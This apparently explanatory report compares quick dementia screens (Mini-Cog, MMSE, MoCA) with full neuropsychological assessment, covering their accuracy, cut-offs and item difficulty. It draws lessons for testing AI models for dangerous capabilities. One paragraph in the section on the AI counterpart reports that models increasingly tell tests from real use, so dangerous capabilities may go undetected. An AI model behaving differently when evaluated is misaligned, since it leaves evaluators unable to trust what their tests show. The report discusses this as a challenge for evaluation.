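# Short and Long Test Batteries for Early Change: What Dementia Screening Can and Cannot Teach AI Capability Evaluation

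## Two kinds of test: quick screens and full assessments

Dementia is a decline in memory, language, reasoning or other mental abilities severe enough to interfere with independent life. About 57 million people had it in 2021, according to *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* (Altuna, 2026), and Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause. Doctors usually test for dementia in two stages. A family doctor or nurse gives a test that takes a few minutes, and if the score is worrying, specialists follow with an assessment that can take hours, sometimes spread over several days. Companies that build advanced AI systems also use two kinds of test. They run quick, cheap tests to see whether a new model might have gained a dangerous ability, and slow, expensive ones to find out whether it has.

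### Mild impairment and dementia

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) falls between normal ageing and dementia. It is a measurable decline that leaves a person largely independent. According to *Diagnosis of Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Porsteinsson, Isaacson and colleagues, 2021), people whose MCI is caused by Alzheimer's struggle for the right word, forget recent conversations or get lost in familiar surroundings. People with dementia lose their independence, first in complicated tasks such as paying bills or managing medicines, and later in basic ones like washing and dressing.

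Daily function, then, separates MCI from dementia. Altuna describes two patients with similarly poor memory, one who still manages alone and has MCI, and another who no longer does and has dementia. No memory test can tell them apart by itself. MCI also does not always lead to dementia. In the studies that Porsteinsson and colleagues cite, between 33% and 70% of people with MCI due to Alzheimer's progressed to dementia within about three to four years.

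The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, calls these conditions mild and major neurocognitive disorder. The two sets of terms are nearly interchangeable, but Wise and Aga note in Psychiatric Times' *Diagnostic Considerations in Clinical Cognitive Assessment* that DSM-5 sets a slightly stricter standard of independence for the mild form than the current Alzheimer's criteria set for MCI.

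### Three quick screens

The Mini-Cog is the shortest of the common tests. In Borson's *Mini-Cog™ Instructions for Administration & Scoring*, the examiner reads out three unrelated words, such as banana, sunrise and chair, and the person repeats them. The person then turns a printed circle into a clock by filling in the numbers and setting the hands to ten past eleven. Finally, the examiner asks for the three words again. Each word recalled without a hint earns one point and a correct clock earns two, so the total runs from 0 to 5. Drawing the clock tests planning and spatial sense and also keeps the person from rehearsing the words, so the *Instructions for the Mini-Cog Test* from Ireland's health service, the HSE, call it an "informative distractor".

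Borson and colleagues developed the test around 2000 for non-specialists to screen for dementia. *Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment in the Preoperative Setting* reports that the original study of the test and a later one excluded people with an MCI diagnosis. According to Borson's scoring form, many people with meaningful impairment will score above the usual cut-off.

The Mini-Mental State Examination, or MMSE, is a generation older. Folstein, Folstein and McHugh (1975), in *Mini-mental state*, observed that the available batteries were long; one had 33 questions and took half an hour. Many elderly patients could not tolerate that, so the MMSE has only eleven items. The patient gives the date and the place, repeats three words and recalls them later, and does a mental task such as spelling "world" backwards. On one medical practice's copy of the test, *Mini-Mental State Examination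 (MMSE)* (2014), the patient also names a pencil and a watch, folds a piece of paper and puts it on the floor, writes a sentence and copies two interlocking pentagons.

Nyenhuis and Reckow (2023) observe in *Office- and Bedside-based Screening for Cognitive Impairment and the Dementias* that questions about orientation and language count heavily toward the total MMSE score. They say the test was originally meant to detect dementia in older people and distinguish it from other causes of decline, such as depression. Support for the MMSE has since declined. Wise and Aga report a recommendation to use it only for patients who have an earlier MMSE score to compare with. Nyenhuis and Reckow still suggest it for an elderly person with suspected dementia when a false positive would be worse than a missed case.

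Unlike the MMSE, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, or MoCA, was designed to detect MCI. *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, MoCA*, by Nasreddine, Phillips and colleagues (2005), describes it as a ten-minute tool for front-line physicians. It has 30 points like the MMSE, but the tasks are harder. The test sheet, Nasreddine's *Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA)*, asks people to remember five words instead of three and recall them after five minutes. Other items include subtracting sevens from 60, tapping at every letter A in a long string, producing at least eleven words that begin with B in one minute, and saying what a hammer and a screwdriver have in common. People with twelve years of schooling or less get an extra point, because education affects the score.

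The reviews by Altuna and by Nyenhuis and Reckow give roughly these times and cut-offs:

| Test | Time | Points | Score that usually counts as impaired | Original target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Cog | about 3 minutes | 0–5 | 2 or below | Dementia |
| MMSE | 5–10 minutes | 0–30 | 23 or below | Dementia |
| MoCA | 10–15 minutes | 0–30 | 25 or below | MCI |

Scores on the MMSE and the MoCA are easy to confuse because both tests are scored out of 30. Their pass marks differ, so a score of 24 passes on the MMSE but fails on the MoCA.

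All three are screens, which this report calls short batteries. A short battery is a quick, cheap test or set of tests used to decide whether a person needs more testing. A low score can come from depression, poor hearing, little schooling or a second language, and Nyenhuis and Reckow warn that psychiatric symptoms alone may explain a result one or two points below the cut-off. Altuna argues that a positive screen should start a diagnostic process and should never be used on its own to label a person. The Alzheimer's Association takes the same view of screens. *Clinical Practice Guideline on Cognitive Assessments* (Tampi, Rentz and colleagues, 2025) describes a guideline in preparation to help primary care doctors identify people who may benefit from further evaluation.

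### The full assessment

A long battery is a slow, costly assessment used to determine whether the condition is present. In the clinic, its core is neuropsychological testing. Wise and Aga call this the gold standard for assessing cognition, but add that it is not always available, necessary or easy for impaired patients to sit through. It typically takes two to four hours, according to Locke, Langlais and colleagues in *Longitudinal neuropsychological evaluation allows diagnosis of MCI with less severe memory change*.

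The protocol for a research study, *New Therapeutics in Alzheimer's Disease Longitudinal Cohort study (NTAD)*, describes a single session of 24 tests, with about 115 minutes of testing and two breaks. Participants learn a list of words, listen to a story and copy a figure, then recall all three after several other tasks. They later take tests of reaction time, attention and spatial memory.

The extra length provides detail that a three-minute test cannot. Wise and Aga explain that tests with repeated attempts at learning a list, hints at recall, and a long delay best separate people with early Alzheimer's from healthy older adults. The hints help to show where memory is failing. If a hint brings a word back, the person had stored it but could not find it. If a hint hardly helps, the word may never have been stored, a pattern clinicians regard as strongly suggestive of typical Alzheimer's.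 The Mini-Cog has three words, a short delay and no hints, so both people would lose the point for the missed word.

A neuropsychologist then compares each score with those of people of similar age and background, and looks at the pattern across different abilities. The tests are only part of the diagnosis. *Evaluating Cognition Across Aging and Traumatic Brain Injury* (Pappolla, Pappolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an older patient whose test results fitted early Alzheimer's. A caregiver then mentioned visual hallucinations and sharp swings in alertness over the day, and a physical examination found stiffness and slowed movement. Together, these signs pointed to dementia with Lewy bodies instead. The patient had not reported the hallucinations, and none of the tests would have caught them.

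Doctors increasingly add biomarkers, which are measurable biological signs of disease. Porsteinsson and colleagues follow a 63-year-old man through the whole sequence. He went to his doctor after two years of short-term memory loss, and his wife said his coworkers could see him falling behind in his job. He scored 21 out of 30 on the MoCA, which gave his doctors a reason to keep looking. Blood tests found no reversible cause, a brain scan showed shrinkage of the hippocampus (a region that memory depends on), and his spinal fluid had the abnormal levels of amyloid and tau proteins that mark Alzheimer's. His doctors named Alzheimer's as the most likely cause only after they had these results.

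Researchers usually check short tests against the full assessment, which serves as the reference standard, or best available judgement of the truth. *Differentiating Patients at the Memory Clinic With Simple Reaction Time Variables* describes a full assessment at a Swedish memory clinic, where a team examines each patient over several days, with a neuropsychological battery of about two hours. The best available judgement can still be wrong. Wise and Aga cite an autopsy study of 179 people diagnosed with probable Alzheimer's dementia, which found that 12% did not have Alzheimer's. Those errors concern the cause of the dementia, which is harder to establish than its presence.

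### What a score means

Suppose 1,000 people take a short test and 100 of them have dementia. That share, 10%, is the base rate. The test flags 80 of the 100, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it flags, is 80%. It clears 720 of the 900 people without dementia, so its specificity, the share of people without dementia that it clears, is also 80%. It wrongly flags the other 180.

A doctor who has just seen a positive result needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the chance that a positive result is right. In this example it is 31%, because only 80 of the 260 people who tested positive have dementia. The negative predictive value is much higher, at 97%, because 720 of the 740 people who tested negative don't have dementia.

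These last two numbers change with the base rate even if the test stays the same. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have dementia, both predictive values would be 80%. *The diagnostic accuracy of the Mini-Cog screening tool* (Abayomi, Sritharan and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies from different settings and found a similar pattern in practice. A positive Mini-Cog was right 54% of the time in primary care and the community, where 20% of people were impaired, and 81% of the time in memory clinics and similar services, where 58% were.

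Someone has to choose the cut-off, which is the score at which a result changes from negative to positive. A person who scores 3 on the Mini-Cog passes under the usual rule. But Borson recommends counting any score below 4 as positive when it matters more to catch every case, and under that rule a 3 is a reason for further tests.

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy for the people taking it, so scores bunch at the top and differences among strong performers disappear. A retired engineer might score 30 on the MMSE at sixty-five and 29 at seventy, despite a decline that is obvious to her husband, because the questions are still well within her ability. A floor effect occurs when a test is too hard, so scores bunch at the bottom. A patient with moderate dementia and another with severe dementia may both score 0 on the Mini-Cog, so their scores don't show that one is much worse off.

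### The AI counterpart

In AI, the condition being tested for is a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer has linked in advance to serious risk and required safeguards. A standard example is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that ability.

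A short battery for an AI model is typically a set of questions or small tasks that software gives and scores. It costs little, and a developer can repeat it on every new version. Its equivalent of the clinical cut-off is an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. A long battery needs people, or at least realistic conditions. Experts may spend days trying to get the model's best performance, or watch it try to break into a practice computer network. They may also compare novices who attempt a task with the model's help to novices who attempt it without.

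A doctor screening for dementia looks for loss, so a low score is the positive result, whereas an AI evaluator looks for gain and worries about a high score. An early change for the doctor is a small slip by someone who used to do well, while for the evaluator it may be the first few successes at something no model could do before. Evaluators also face a difficulty that clinicians meet only occasionally, when a patient has a reason to do badly. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

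### The claim

People sometimes reduce clinical practice to the rule of thumb that quick screens suit mild impairment and longer instruments suit major impairment. The rule makes some sense, since mild complaints tend to turn up first in primary care, where time is short, and a serious condition seems to deserve a more thorough examination. An AI developer who followed the same rule would use short batteries to watch for small, early gains and keep the long ones for models that are already clearly powerful. If the rule is wrong, that developer is relying on short batteries at the stage when change is hardest to detect.

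It is also unclear whether "longer" in the rule means the MoCA compared with the Mini-Cog, or an afternoon with a neuropsychologist compared with either of them. The rule already looks doubtful on both readings. Of the three screens, the shortest was designed to detect dementia and the longest to detect MCI. At the Swedish memory clinic, doctors normally sent only patients who scored 24 or more on the MMSE to the two-hour battery, so the long test went to people who had done better on the short one. Neither fact disproves the rule, because a test may work well for a purpose its designers didn't intend, and the Swedish doctors may only have wanted to spare very impaired patients a long test they would do badly on.

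Two questions remain. The first is whether the rule is true in the clinic when researchers check short and long tests against a proper reference standard. The second is whether anything true there also applies to AI models, which can take the same test thousands of times and whose abilities are rising, not falling.

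## What the clinical studies show about short and long tests

The best support for the rule comes from the Mini-Cog, the shortest of the three screens. Abayomi and colleagues pooled 14 studies of the test and calculated its sensitivity for different levels of impairment, always counting a score of 2 or below as positive. The Mini-Cog caught 84% of people with MCI, 76% of people with dementia, and 67% in studies that counted either condition as a case. Specificity hardly varied, at 79%, 83% and 83% respectively. Taken at face value, a three-minute test finds mild impairment more reliably than it finds dementia, as the rule predicts.

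Each of these figures comes from a different set of studies, with different patients and different ways of deciding who was impaired. Everyone in the combined category has either MCI or dementia, so in any one group of people the combined sensitivity would have to fall between the other two, but here it is lower than both. In five of the eight data sets behind the 67%, the researchers used an MMSE score to decide who was impaired, so they were checking one short test against another.

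The 84% also rests on only two studies, with 270 people between them, 102 of whom had MCI. Abayomi and colleagues measured how far the studies disagreed using I², which is 0% when results differ no more than chance would explain and approaches 100% when almost all the variation is real. For sensitivity to MCI, it was 96%. I² was about as high for the dementia and combined figures, but those average over six and eight data sets. An average of two results that disagree this badly doesn't tell a doctor much, so each study is worth looking at separately.

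### The two studies of mild impairment

Limpawattana and Manjavong (2021), in *The Mini-Cog, Clock Drawing Test, and Three-Item Recall Test*, tested 150 older outpatients without dementia at a Thai university hospital. A geriatrician who had not seen the test results diagnosed MCI in 42 of them. Under the more common scoring rule, the Mini-Cog was positive for 27 of the 42 (64%), although the paper's accuracy table gives 57%. A stricter rule, which fails anyone who recalls fewer than two words regardless of their clock drawing, caught 69%. These figures are all well below 84%, so the other study must have raised the average.

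Pourshams, Galvin and colleagues (2022), in *Validity and reliability of the Farsi version of the ascertain dementia 8-item*, mainly studied the AD8, a questionnaire about the patient that a relative answers. For comparison, they gave the Mini-Cog to 60 people with MCI at two clinics in Tehran and to 60 healthy people. Their table lists a sensitivity of 98% for the Mini-Cog, which means 59 of the 60 patients, and a specificity of 77%. Adding the 27 of 42 from Thailand gives 86 of 102, which is the 84% in the meta-analysis.

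The reported sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 77% are almost certainly swapped. The healthy people in Tehran averaged 4.5 out of 5 on the Mini-Cog. If specificity had been 77%, 14 of the 60 would have scored 2 or less, and the average could not have been above 4.3 even if the other 46 had all scored 5. The predictive values in the same table also suggest a swap. With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 77% would make 81% of positive results and 97% of negative results correct. The table gives 98% for positive results and 81% for negative ones, which is what a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 98% would produce.

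This would not be the paper's only error. The abstract gives the AD8's sensitivity as 80% and its specificity as 83%, but part of the results section reverses the two figures. The paper also reports that an MMSE cut-off of below 27 identified 81% of the patients, which is impossible for a group whose average score was 28.4.

With the Mini-Cog's two figures swapped back, the test identified about 46 of the 60 Iranian patients, and its pooled sensitivity for MCI falls from 84% to about 72%, slightly below the 76% for dementia. This removes the test's apparent advantage in detecting mild impairment, but the gap is too small, and the samples too different, to show that dementia is easier to detect.

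The Iranian study would have been weak evidence even without the misprint. The psychiatrists who gave the tests were not blinded, although Abayomi and colleagues had made blinding a condition for including a study. Pourshams and colleagues also compared diagnosed patients with people whom two psychiatrists had already checked for any impairment. This made the groups easier to tell apart, because it left out the borderline cases that are common in an ordinary clinic.

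### One test, one group of patients

As people's memory and thinking get worse, their scores drop, so more of them should fail a fixed cut-off and sensitivity should rise with severity. In *Utility of the Mini-Cog for Detection of Cognitive Impairment in Primary Care*, Carnero-Pardo, Cruz-Orduña and colleagues (2013) pooled two Spanish studies of 307 people who had complained to their family doctor about their memory or thinking, or whose doctor or family had noticed a problem. People with normal cognition averaged 2.9 on the Mini-Cog, people with MCI 1.7, and people with dementia 0.4. A typical person with MCI failed narrowly and would have passed by remembering one more word, while a typical person with dementia scored well below the passing mark.

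The cleanest comparison of sensitivity to dementia and MCI comes from a neurology clinic in Liverpool. In *Mini-Cog versus Codex (cognitive disorders examination) Is there a difference?*, Larner (2020) studied 162 consecutive patients, of whom 44 had dementia, 26 had MCI and 92 had memory complaints but neither condition. With the same scoring rule throughout, the Mini-Cog detected 39 of the 44 dementia cases (89%) and 18 of the 26 MCI cases (69%). The sensitivity of Codex, a three-minute test, fell further, from 84% for dementia to 42% for MCI.

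Larner's 69% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 26 MCI patients. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 87%, which overlaps the range for dementia. Larner also calculated the Mini-Cog scores afterwards from longer tests the patients had already taken. Still, one clinician made all the diagnoses in one clinic, so the comparison avoids the worst problem with the pooled figures. *Diagnostic accuracy of cognitive screening tools validated for older adults in Iran* supports the same ordering, citing sensitivities between 76% and 99% for dementia and describing the Mini-Cog as less reliable for MCI.

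Larner's data also show how much specificity depends on who counts as healthy. The Mini-Cog's specificity for dementia was a mediocre 74%, because 31 patients without dementia tested positive. But 18 of those 31 had MCI, and a doctor looking for any impairment would want to find them. Among the 92 patients with neither condition, specificity was 86%.

### How the mix of patients changes the result

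The Mini-Cog's worst result comes from a group whose impairment was mostly mild. In *Screening for cognitive impairment*, Holsinger, Plassman and colleagues (2012) tested 630 older US veterans who lived independently and had no previous diagnosis of dementia, and found dementia in 21 and milder impairment in 248. According to *How to choose the most appropriate cognitive test to evaluate cognitive complaints*, a guide for family doctors, the Mini-Cog detected 39% of the impaired veterans, with a specificity of 78%.

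The sensitivity for the milder cases must have been close to that. The test caught about 105 of the 269 impaired veterans. It caught 34% of those without dementia if the 105 included all 21 people with dementia, and 42% if they included none. So the Mini-Cog missed more than half of those with mild impairment in a group of fairly healthy older people, where a screen for early change would be most useful.

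In 2005 Borson and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 84% for any impairment in a sample of 371 people, using the same test and cut-off. Carnero-Pardo and colleagues think the difference could be due to the share of patients with dementia, which was 3% among the veterans and roughly 40% in Borson's sample. Among the Spanish patients the share was 21%, and the test's overall accuracy was also between its accuracy in the other two samples.

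Suppose the Mini-Cog detects 90% of people with dementia and 35% of people with milder impairment. Among the veterans, where 8% of the impaired people had dementia, it would detect 39% of all impaired people. In Borson's sample, where about two thirds of the impaired people had dementia, it would detect 72%. The difference in the share with dementia would alone nearly double the test's sensitivity, which accounts for most, but not all, of the gap between 39% and 84%.

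The rest may arise because two groups of people with the same diagnosis, such as MCI, can be very different. Thissen, de Jonghe and colleagues (2009), in *Validity of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment Dutch version (MoCA-D)*, gave the MoCA to 25 people with MCI from a clinic and 37 from a population study. The clinic patients averaged 22.9 out of 30, while the people from the population study averaged 25.0, the same as the healthy controls. People usually go to a memory clinic because they or their family have noticed something wrong, so clinic patients probably have more obvious MCI. A test that performs well in a clinic may do much worse with people who haven't sought help.

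The same pattern appears outside dementia. Abayomi and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 7,000 studies of diagnostic tests in which a higher base rate went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Sensitivity and specificity shouldn't in principle depend on the base rate, but a setting with more cases also tends to have more severe cases and more people who fall between healthy and ill.

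### Three minutes against ten

A better way to test the rule is to give the same people both a short screen and a longer one. Limpawattana and Manjavong describe one such study, of Chinese outpatients, in which the Mini-Cog detected 85% to 88% of MCI cases, depending on the patients' level of schooling. The MMSE, which takes two or three times as long, detected 56% to 65%. This is stronger evidence for the rule than the pooled 84%, because differences between samples can't explain the gap.

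In a Spanish study by Carnero-Pardo and colleagues, the MMSE was more accurate than the Mini-Cog. Its area under the curve (AUC), which summarises accuracy across all possible cut-offs, was 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the Mini-Cog. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen impaired person does worse on the test than a randomly chosen unimpaired one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. At the usual cut-off, the Mini-Cog correctly identified 78% of people with MCI or dementia but only 59% of people with neither. The MMSE, at a cut-off chosen to suit the sample, correctly identified 76% of each group.

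Schooling may be part of the reason. Half of the Spanish patients had not finished primary school, and 16 of them did not try to draw the clock, which loses two of the Mini-Cog's five points. But at one of the two sites, the clock drawing was also part of the assessment that decided the diagnosis, which should have made the Mini-Cog look more accurate. Carnero-Pardo and colleagues advised against using it in primary care, particularly where few people are likely to have undiagnosed dementia.

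In a third comparison, the veterans took the 3MS, an expanded version of the MMSE that takes about 17 minutes. The Mini-Cog was about as sensitive to impairment, though it takes about 14 minutes less (Holsinger, Plassman and Stechuchak, 2012, *The Mini-Cog had sensitivity similar to the longer 3MS*).

These comparisons support neither the rule nor its opposite, most likely because the MMSE is a weak test for MCI whatever its length. *Is the MMSE enough for MCI?* (2025) covers nine studies in which the test's sensitivity to MCI ranged from 6% to 87%, depending on the cut-off and the sample. Only three of the MMSE's 30 points test delayed recall, which is often the first ability to decline. Karimi, Mahboub-Ahari and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Studies on Screening*, found a better sensitivity of 73% in primary care studies, with 83% specificity. But they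 were looking for MCI or mild dementia, and including the dementia cases will have raised the sensitivity.

### The MoCA at the mild end

The MoCA is a fairer example of a longer screen because its designers intended it to detect MCI. In the original 2005 study by Nasreddine and colleagues, it detected 90% of people with MCI, while the MMSE detected 18%. Researchers still cite these figures to justify choosing the MoCA, as in the protocol for *Effects of eight weeks of functional training with blood flow restriction*, an exercise trial that measures cognition before and after training. *A Narrative Review on Cognitive Impairment in Type 2 Diabetes* points out that the MoCA's advantage may come partly from its memory task, which is harder and gives people fewer chances to learn the words.

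Later estimates are lower, as often happens after the first study of a test. De Roeck, De Deyn and colleagues (2019), in *Brief cognitive screening instruments for early detection of Alzheimer’s disease*, averaged 20 studies from memory clinics and similar settings and found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 75% for MCI. Malek-Ahmadi and Nikkhahmanesh (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Montreal cognitive assessment diagnostic accuracy in amnestic mild cognitive impairment*, looked at the form of MCI that mainly affects memory. People with it scored almost five points lower than healthy people on average, and the AUC was 0.84. They also found signs of publication bias, so studies with disappointing results may be missing and 0.84 may be too high.

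The MoCA is also more sensitive to dementia than to MCI. De Roeck and colleagues report a sensitivity of 93% for Alzheimer's dementia in clinics, nine points higher than for MCI. Wise and Aga, in Psychiatric Times, report a bigger difference for the SLUMS, a test of similar length. Its diagnostic accuracy is 74% to 77% for MCI and 96% to 98% for dementia.

A very short test can be much worse at detecting MCI than dementia. The Six-Item Screener, which takes two to five minutes, detected 89% of people with Alzheimer's dementia in one study reviewed by De Roeck and colleagues, but 34% of people with MCI in another. The studies had different patients, which may explain some of the 55-point drop, but probably not all of it, since the MoCA dropped only nine points. The larger drop for the shorter test suggests that short tests are not the right tool for detecting mild impairment.

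A longer test is not always more accurate, though. In the studies that De Roeck and colleagues found, the 20-minute RUDAS detected only 57% of people with MCI, while the three-minute Phototest detected 77% with about the same specificity. Both figures come from just two small studies. Larner mentions earlier work showing that screens with more items tend to be more accurate. That may well be true on average, but the content of the items matters at least as much.

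The family doctors' guide prefers the longer screen for possible mild impairment. In the only primary care study of the MoCA in its table, which had 107 people, the test caught 86% of those with MCI or dementia. A negative result was right 94% of the time, but a positive result was right only 56% of the time, so nearly half of the people who failed had neither condition. The guide accepts these false positives because its aim is to rule impairment out safely.

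All these figures make the tests look somewhat better than they are. Of the 89 papers on pen-and-paper screens that De Roeck and colleagues reviewed, 80 used patients from memory clinics, and the Dutch results suggest that this affects the scores of people with MCI.

### Screens against the full assessment

When the longer test is a full neuropsychological assessment, researchers can't calculate its sensitivity in the usual way, because it is normally part of the reference standard. They can only ask how often a screen would have led to a different diagnosis, and in which direction.

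Weinstein and colleagues (2022) compared short and long testing in 431 older adults who had MCI, a history of depression, or both. A group of experts diagnosed each person twice, once from full testing and once from the MoCA together with the DSM-5 criteria. *Diagnosing Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Siegfreid, 2024) reports that the two methods disagreed about 103 people. In 91 of those cases, full testing indicated the more severe impairment. Random disagreements would have split about evenly, so the shorter method was biased towards rating people as healthier than full testing did.

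The experts were not blinded, and three quarters of the participants had a college degree, which may have helped them do well on the MoCA. Siegfreid concludes that the MoCA may miss almost a quarter of MCI cases, but the figures don't quite support this. The 103 people are 24% of everyone in the study, with or without MCI, so the share of MCI cases missed could be higher or lower. Despite the missed cases, Siegfreid thinks most patients don't need full testing to screen for MCI, and would keep it for people with complicating factors such as past depression or a family history of Alzheimer's.

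Researchers are also interested in tests that fall between a ten-minute screen and an afternoon of testing. In November 2026, Boston University's *One-Hour Test Could Help Doctors Better Spot Memory Problems* described a one-hour memory test that could help doctors identify early problems in veterans. The researchers wanted to work around a shortage of neuropsychologists, the length of the usual batteries and the wait for written reports. They shortened the long battery with early impairment in mind, although the rule implies that early impairment is where an hour of testing is least needed.

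### Where the rule might come from

Some clinical references come close to half of the rule. PsychDB, an online psychiatry reference, describes the MoCA as "best used for screening for mild neurocognitive disorder". This is reasonable advice about which screen to choose, because the MoCA has an advantage over the MMSE among people with mild symptoms or more education. But the MoCA is the longest of the three common screens, so the advice doesn't favor shorter tests. A reader could easily misapply what it says about one brief test to brief tests in general.

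Ravdin, commenting on a 2014 study of false positives in MCI, states the opposite of the rule. She writes that full neuropsychological assessment is better suited than bedside screening to detecting MCI, telling its subtypes apart and following its course, because people with MCI still function so well. According to the study's title, comprehensive assessment also reduces false positive diagnoses. A long battery can therefore find people whom a screen misses and clear people whom the screen wrongly flags.

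### The verdict

The table below gives the main results. Rows from the same study are the safest to compare with each other.

| Test | Minutes | Target | Sample | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Cog | about 3 | MCI | 270 people in two studies (Abayomi and colleagues) | 84%; about 72% if the likely misprint is corrected | 79% as published |
| Mini-Cog | about 3 | Dementia | 4,772 people in six studies (Abayomi and colleagues) | 76% | 83% |
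| Mini-Cog | about 3 | MCI | 118 clinic patients (Larner) | 69% | 86% |
| Mini-Cog | about 3 | Dementia | 162 clinic patients (Larner) | 89% | 74% |
| Mini-Cog | about 3 | Either | 630 veterans (Holsinger and colleagues) | 39% | 78% |
| Mini-Cog | about 3 | Either | 307 primary care patients (Carnero-Pardo and colleagues) | 78% | 59% |
| MMSE | 5–10 | Either | The same 307 patients (Carnero-Pardo and colleagues) | 76% | 76% |
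| MMSE | 5–10 | MCI or mild dementia | Primary care studies (Karimi and colleagues) | 73% | 83% |
| Six-Item Screener | 2–5 | MCI | One clinic study (De Roeck and colleagues) | 34% | 90% |
| Six-Item Screener | 2–5 | Alzheimer's dementia | One clinic study (De Roeck and colleagues) | 89% | 78% |
| MoCA | 10–15 | MCI | 20 clinic studies (De Roeck and colleagues) | 84% | 75% |
| MoCA | 10–15 | Alzheimer's dementia | Clinic studies (De Roeck and colleagues) | 93% | 91% |

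The rule is wrong about accuracy, and its reverse is closer to the truth. A few minutes of testing will usually detect dementia, but very short tests fail most often on mild impairment, which is also where a full assessment is most likely to change the answer. The evidence that sensitivity rises with severity is fairly solid, because the pattern appears in several different tests and the one prominent exception probably comes from a misprint. The evidence that longer tests work better is weaker. The longer MoCA does well and the short Six-Item Screener does badly, but the results for the Chinese outpatients, the veterans and the RUDAS all show that a longer test can be no better than a short one, or worse.

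Only the rule's point about time holds up. A short test is worth using first because it fits into the appointment, but that doesn't make a negative result reliable.

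## Choosing the questions: length, difficulty, ceilings and floors

Length was a poor guide to how well a clinical test detects mild impairment. For example, the three-minute Phototest detected more people with MCI than the longer RUDAS. One reason is that a question helps only if some test-takers get it right and others get it wrong. A long test can still be too easy or too hard to show a small change.

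### What extra length buys

A person who takes the same test twice will rarely get exactly the same score, since lucky guesses and moments of distraction add noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, so a test with a reliability of 0.5 is half noise. Longer tests are more reliable because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many questions. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the size of the effect. If a test has reliability r and someone makes it k times as long, the new reliability is

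kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Tripling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.5 raises its reliability to 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. Tripling the length again, to nine times the original, raises the reliability to only 0.90.

The MMSE is close to this example. Valles-Salgado, Matias-Guiu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Five Cognitive Screening Tests*, tested 140 people who had come to a Madrid hospital about memory loss, and found a reliability of 0.505 for the MMSE. A half-hour version with three times as many questions of the same kind should reach about 0.75. But the MoCA, which also takes ten minutes, had a reliability of 0.896 in the same patients and was no better than the MMSE at identifying who had MCI. Their areas under the curve (AUCs) were 0.791 and 0.795. A reliable test gives consistent scores, but those scores may reflect something other than impairment,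 such as schooling.

The formula also assumes that the new questions are like the old ones. If the old questions are so easy that they barely separate healthy people from mildly impaired ones, the new ones will be too, and a test will need a great many of them to tell the two groups apart.

### How much one question can show

Item response theory puts a number on this by treating each question separately. In its simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, every person has an ability θ and every question has a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance P of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

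P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Someone three logits above the question has odds of about 20 to 1, or a 95% chance.

The information a question gives about a person's ability is I = P(1 − P), where P is the person's chance of answering correctly. It is highest, at 0.25, when P is 50%, and approaches zero as P nears 0% or 100%. The information from each question adds up over a test, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total.

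Six questions matched exactly to a person's level measure that person slightly more precisely than thirty questions that are three logits too easy. The six provide 6 × 0.25 = 1.50 units of information, and the thirty provide 30 × 0.045 = 1.36.

| Gap between person and question | Chance of a right answer | Information per question | Questions needed for 1.50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.250 | 6 |
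| 1 logit too easy | 73% | 0.197 | 8 |
| 2 logits too easy | 88% | 0.105 | 15 |
| 3 logits too easy | 95% | 0.045 | 34 |
| 4 logits too easy | 98% | 0.018 | 85 |

If the same person later declines by three logits, the thirty easy questions will match their new level and provide 7.5 units of information, while the six hard ones will provide only 0.27. A long, easy test therefore measures later decline very well but is bad at showing when decline starts. This fits the clinical finding that screens catch dementia more often than MCI.

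Fuller versions of the model add an allowance for guessing and a discrimination for each question, which is how sharply the chance of success rises around the question's difficulty. In general, information is the square of the slope of P, divided by P(1 − P). On a four-option multiple-choice question, a person three logits above the question's difficulty gives 0.033 units of information, and a person three logits below gives 0.006. Guessing reduces information much more at the bottom of a scale than at the top, because a right answer from a weak test-taker is probably luck.

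### Hard and easy questions in the MMSE and MoCA

Most MMSE questions are too easy to show mild decline. *Item response theory analysis of cognitive tests in people with dementia* (McGrory, Doherty and colleagues, 2014) reviewed four studies covering 2,920 people, most of them moderately impaired. The hardest questions were generally recalling the three words, giving the date and subtracting sevens. The easiest included naming objects and repeating words. In one study of 86 people with Alzheimer's disease, about 83% failed the hardest recall items, but even a patient with a total score of 10 out of 30 was almost certain to name a pencil correctly. Asking someone who scores 27 to name a pencil therefore gives a doctor almost no evidence about whether they have MCI.

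Because the MMSE has so few hard questions, the same loss of ability lowers the score less near the top of the scale. The largest study in the review had 1,207 participants and measured ability in standard deviations from the average. A fall in ability from 3 to 1 lowered the MMSE score by about five points, while an equal fall from 1 to −1 lowered it by about 15. So a five-point drop by someone who started near 30 can reflect as large a decline as a 15-point drop by someone who started lower. The ADAS-Cog, a longer test common in drug trials, has the same problem. Three points can represent 0.85 standard deviations of ability at its mild end but only 0.14 among more impaired patients.

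In the 1,207-person study, researchers tried to build a more even scale by choosing questions from the MMSE, another short test and a questionnaire about daily function. The new scale was better at distinguishing among severely impaired people. It was still poor at the mild end because none of the three sources had enough hard questions, and fixing that would have required writing new ones.

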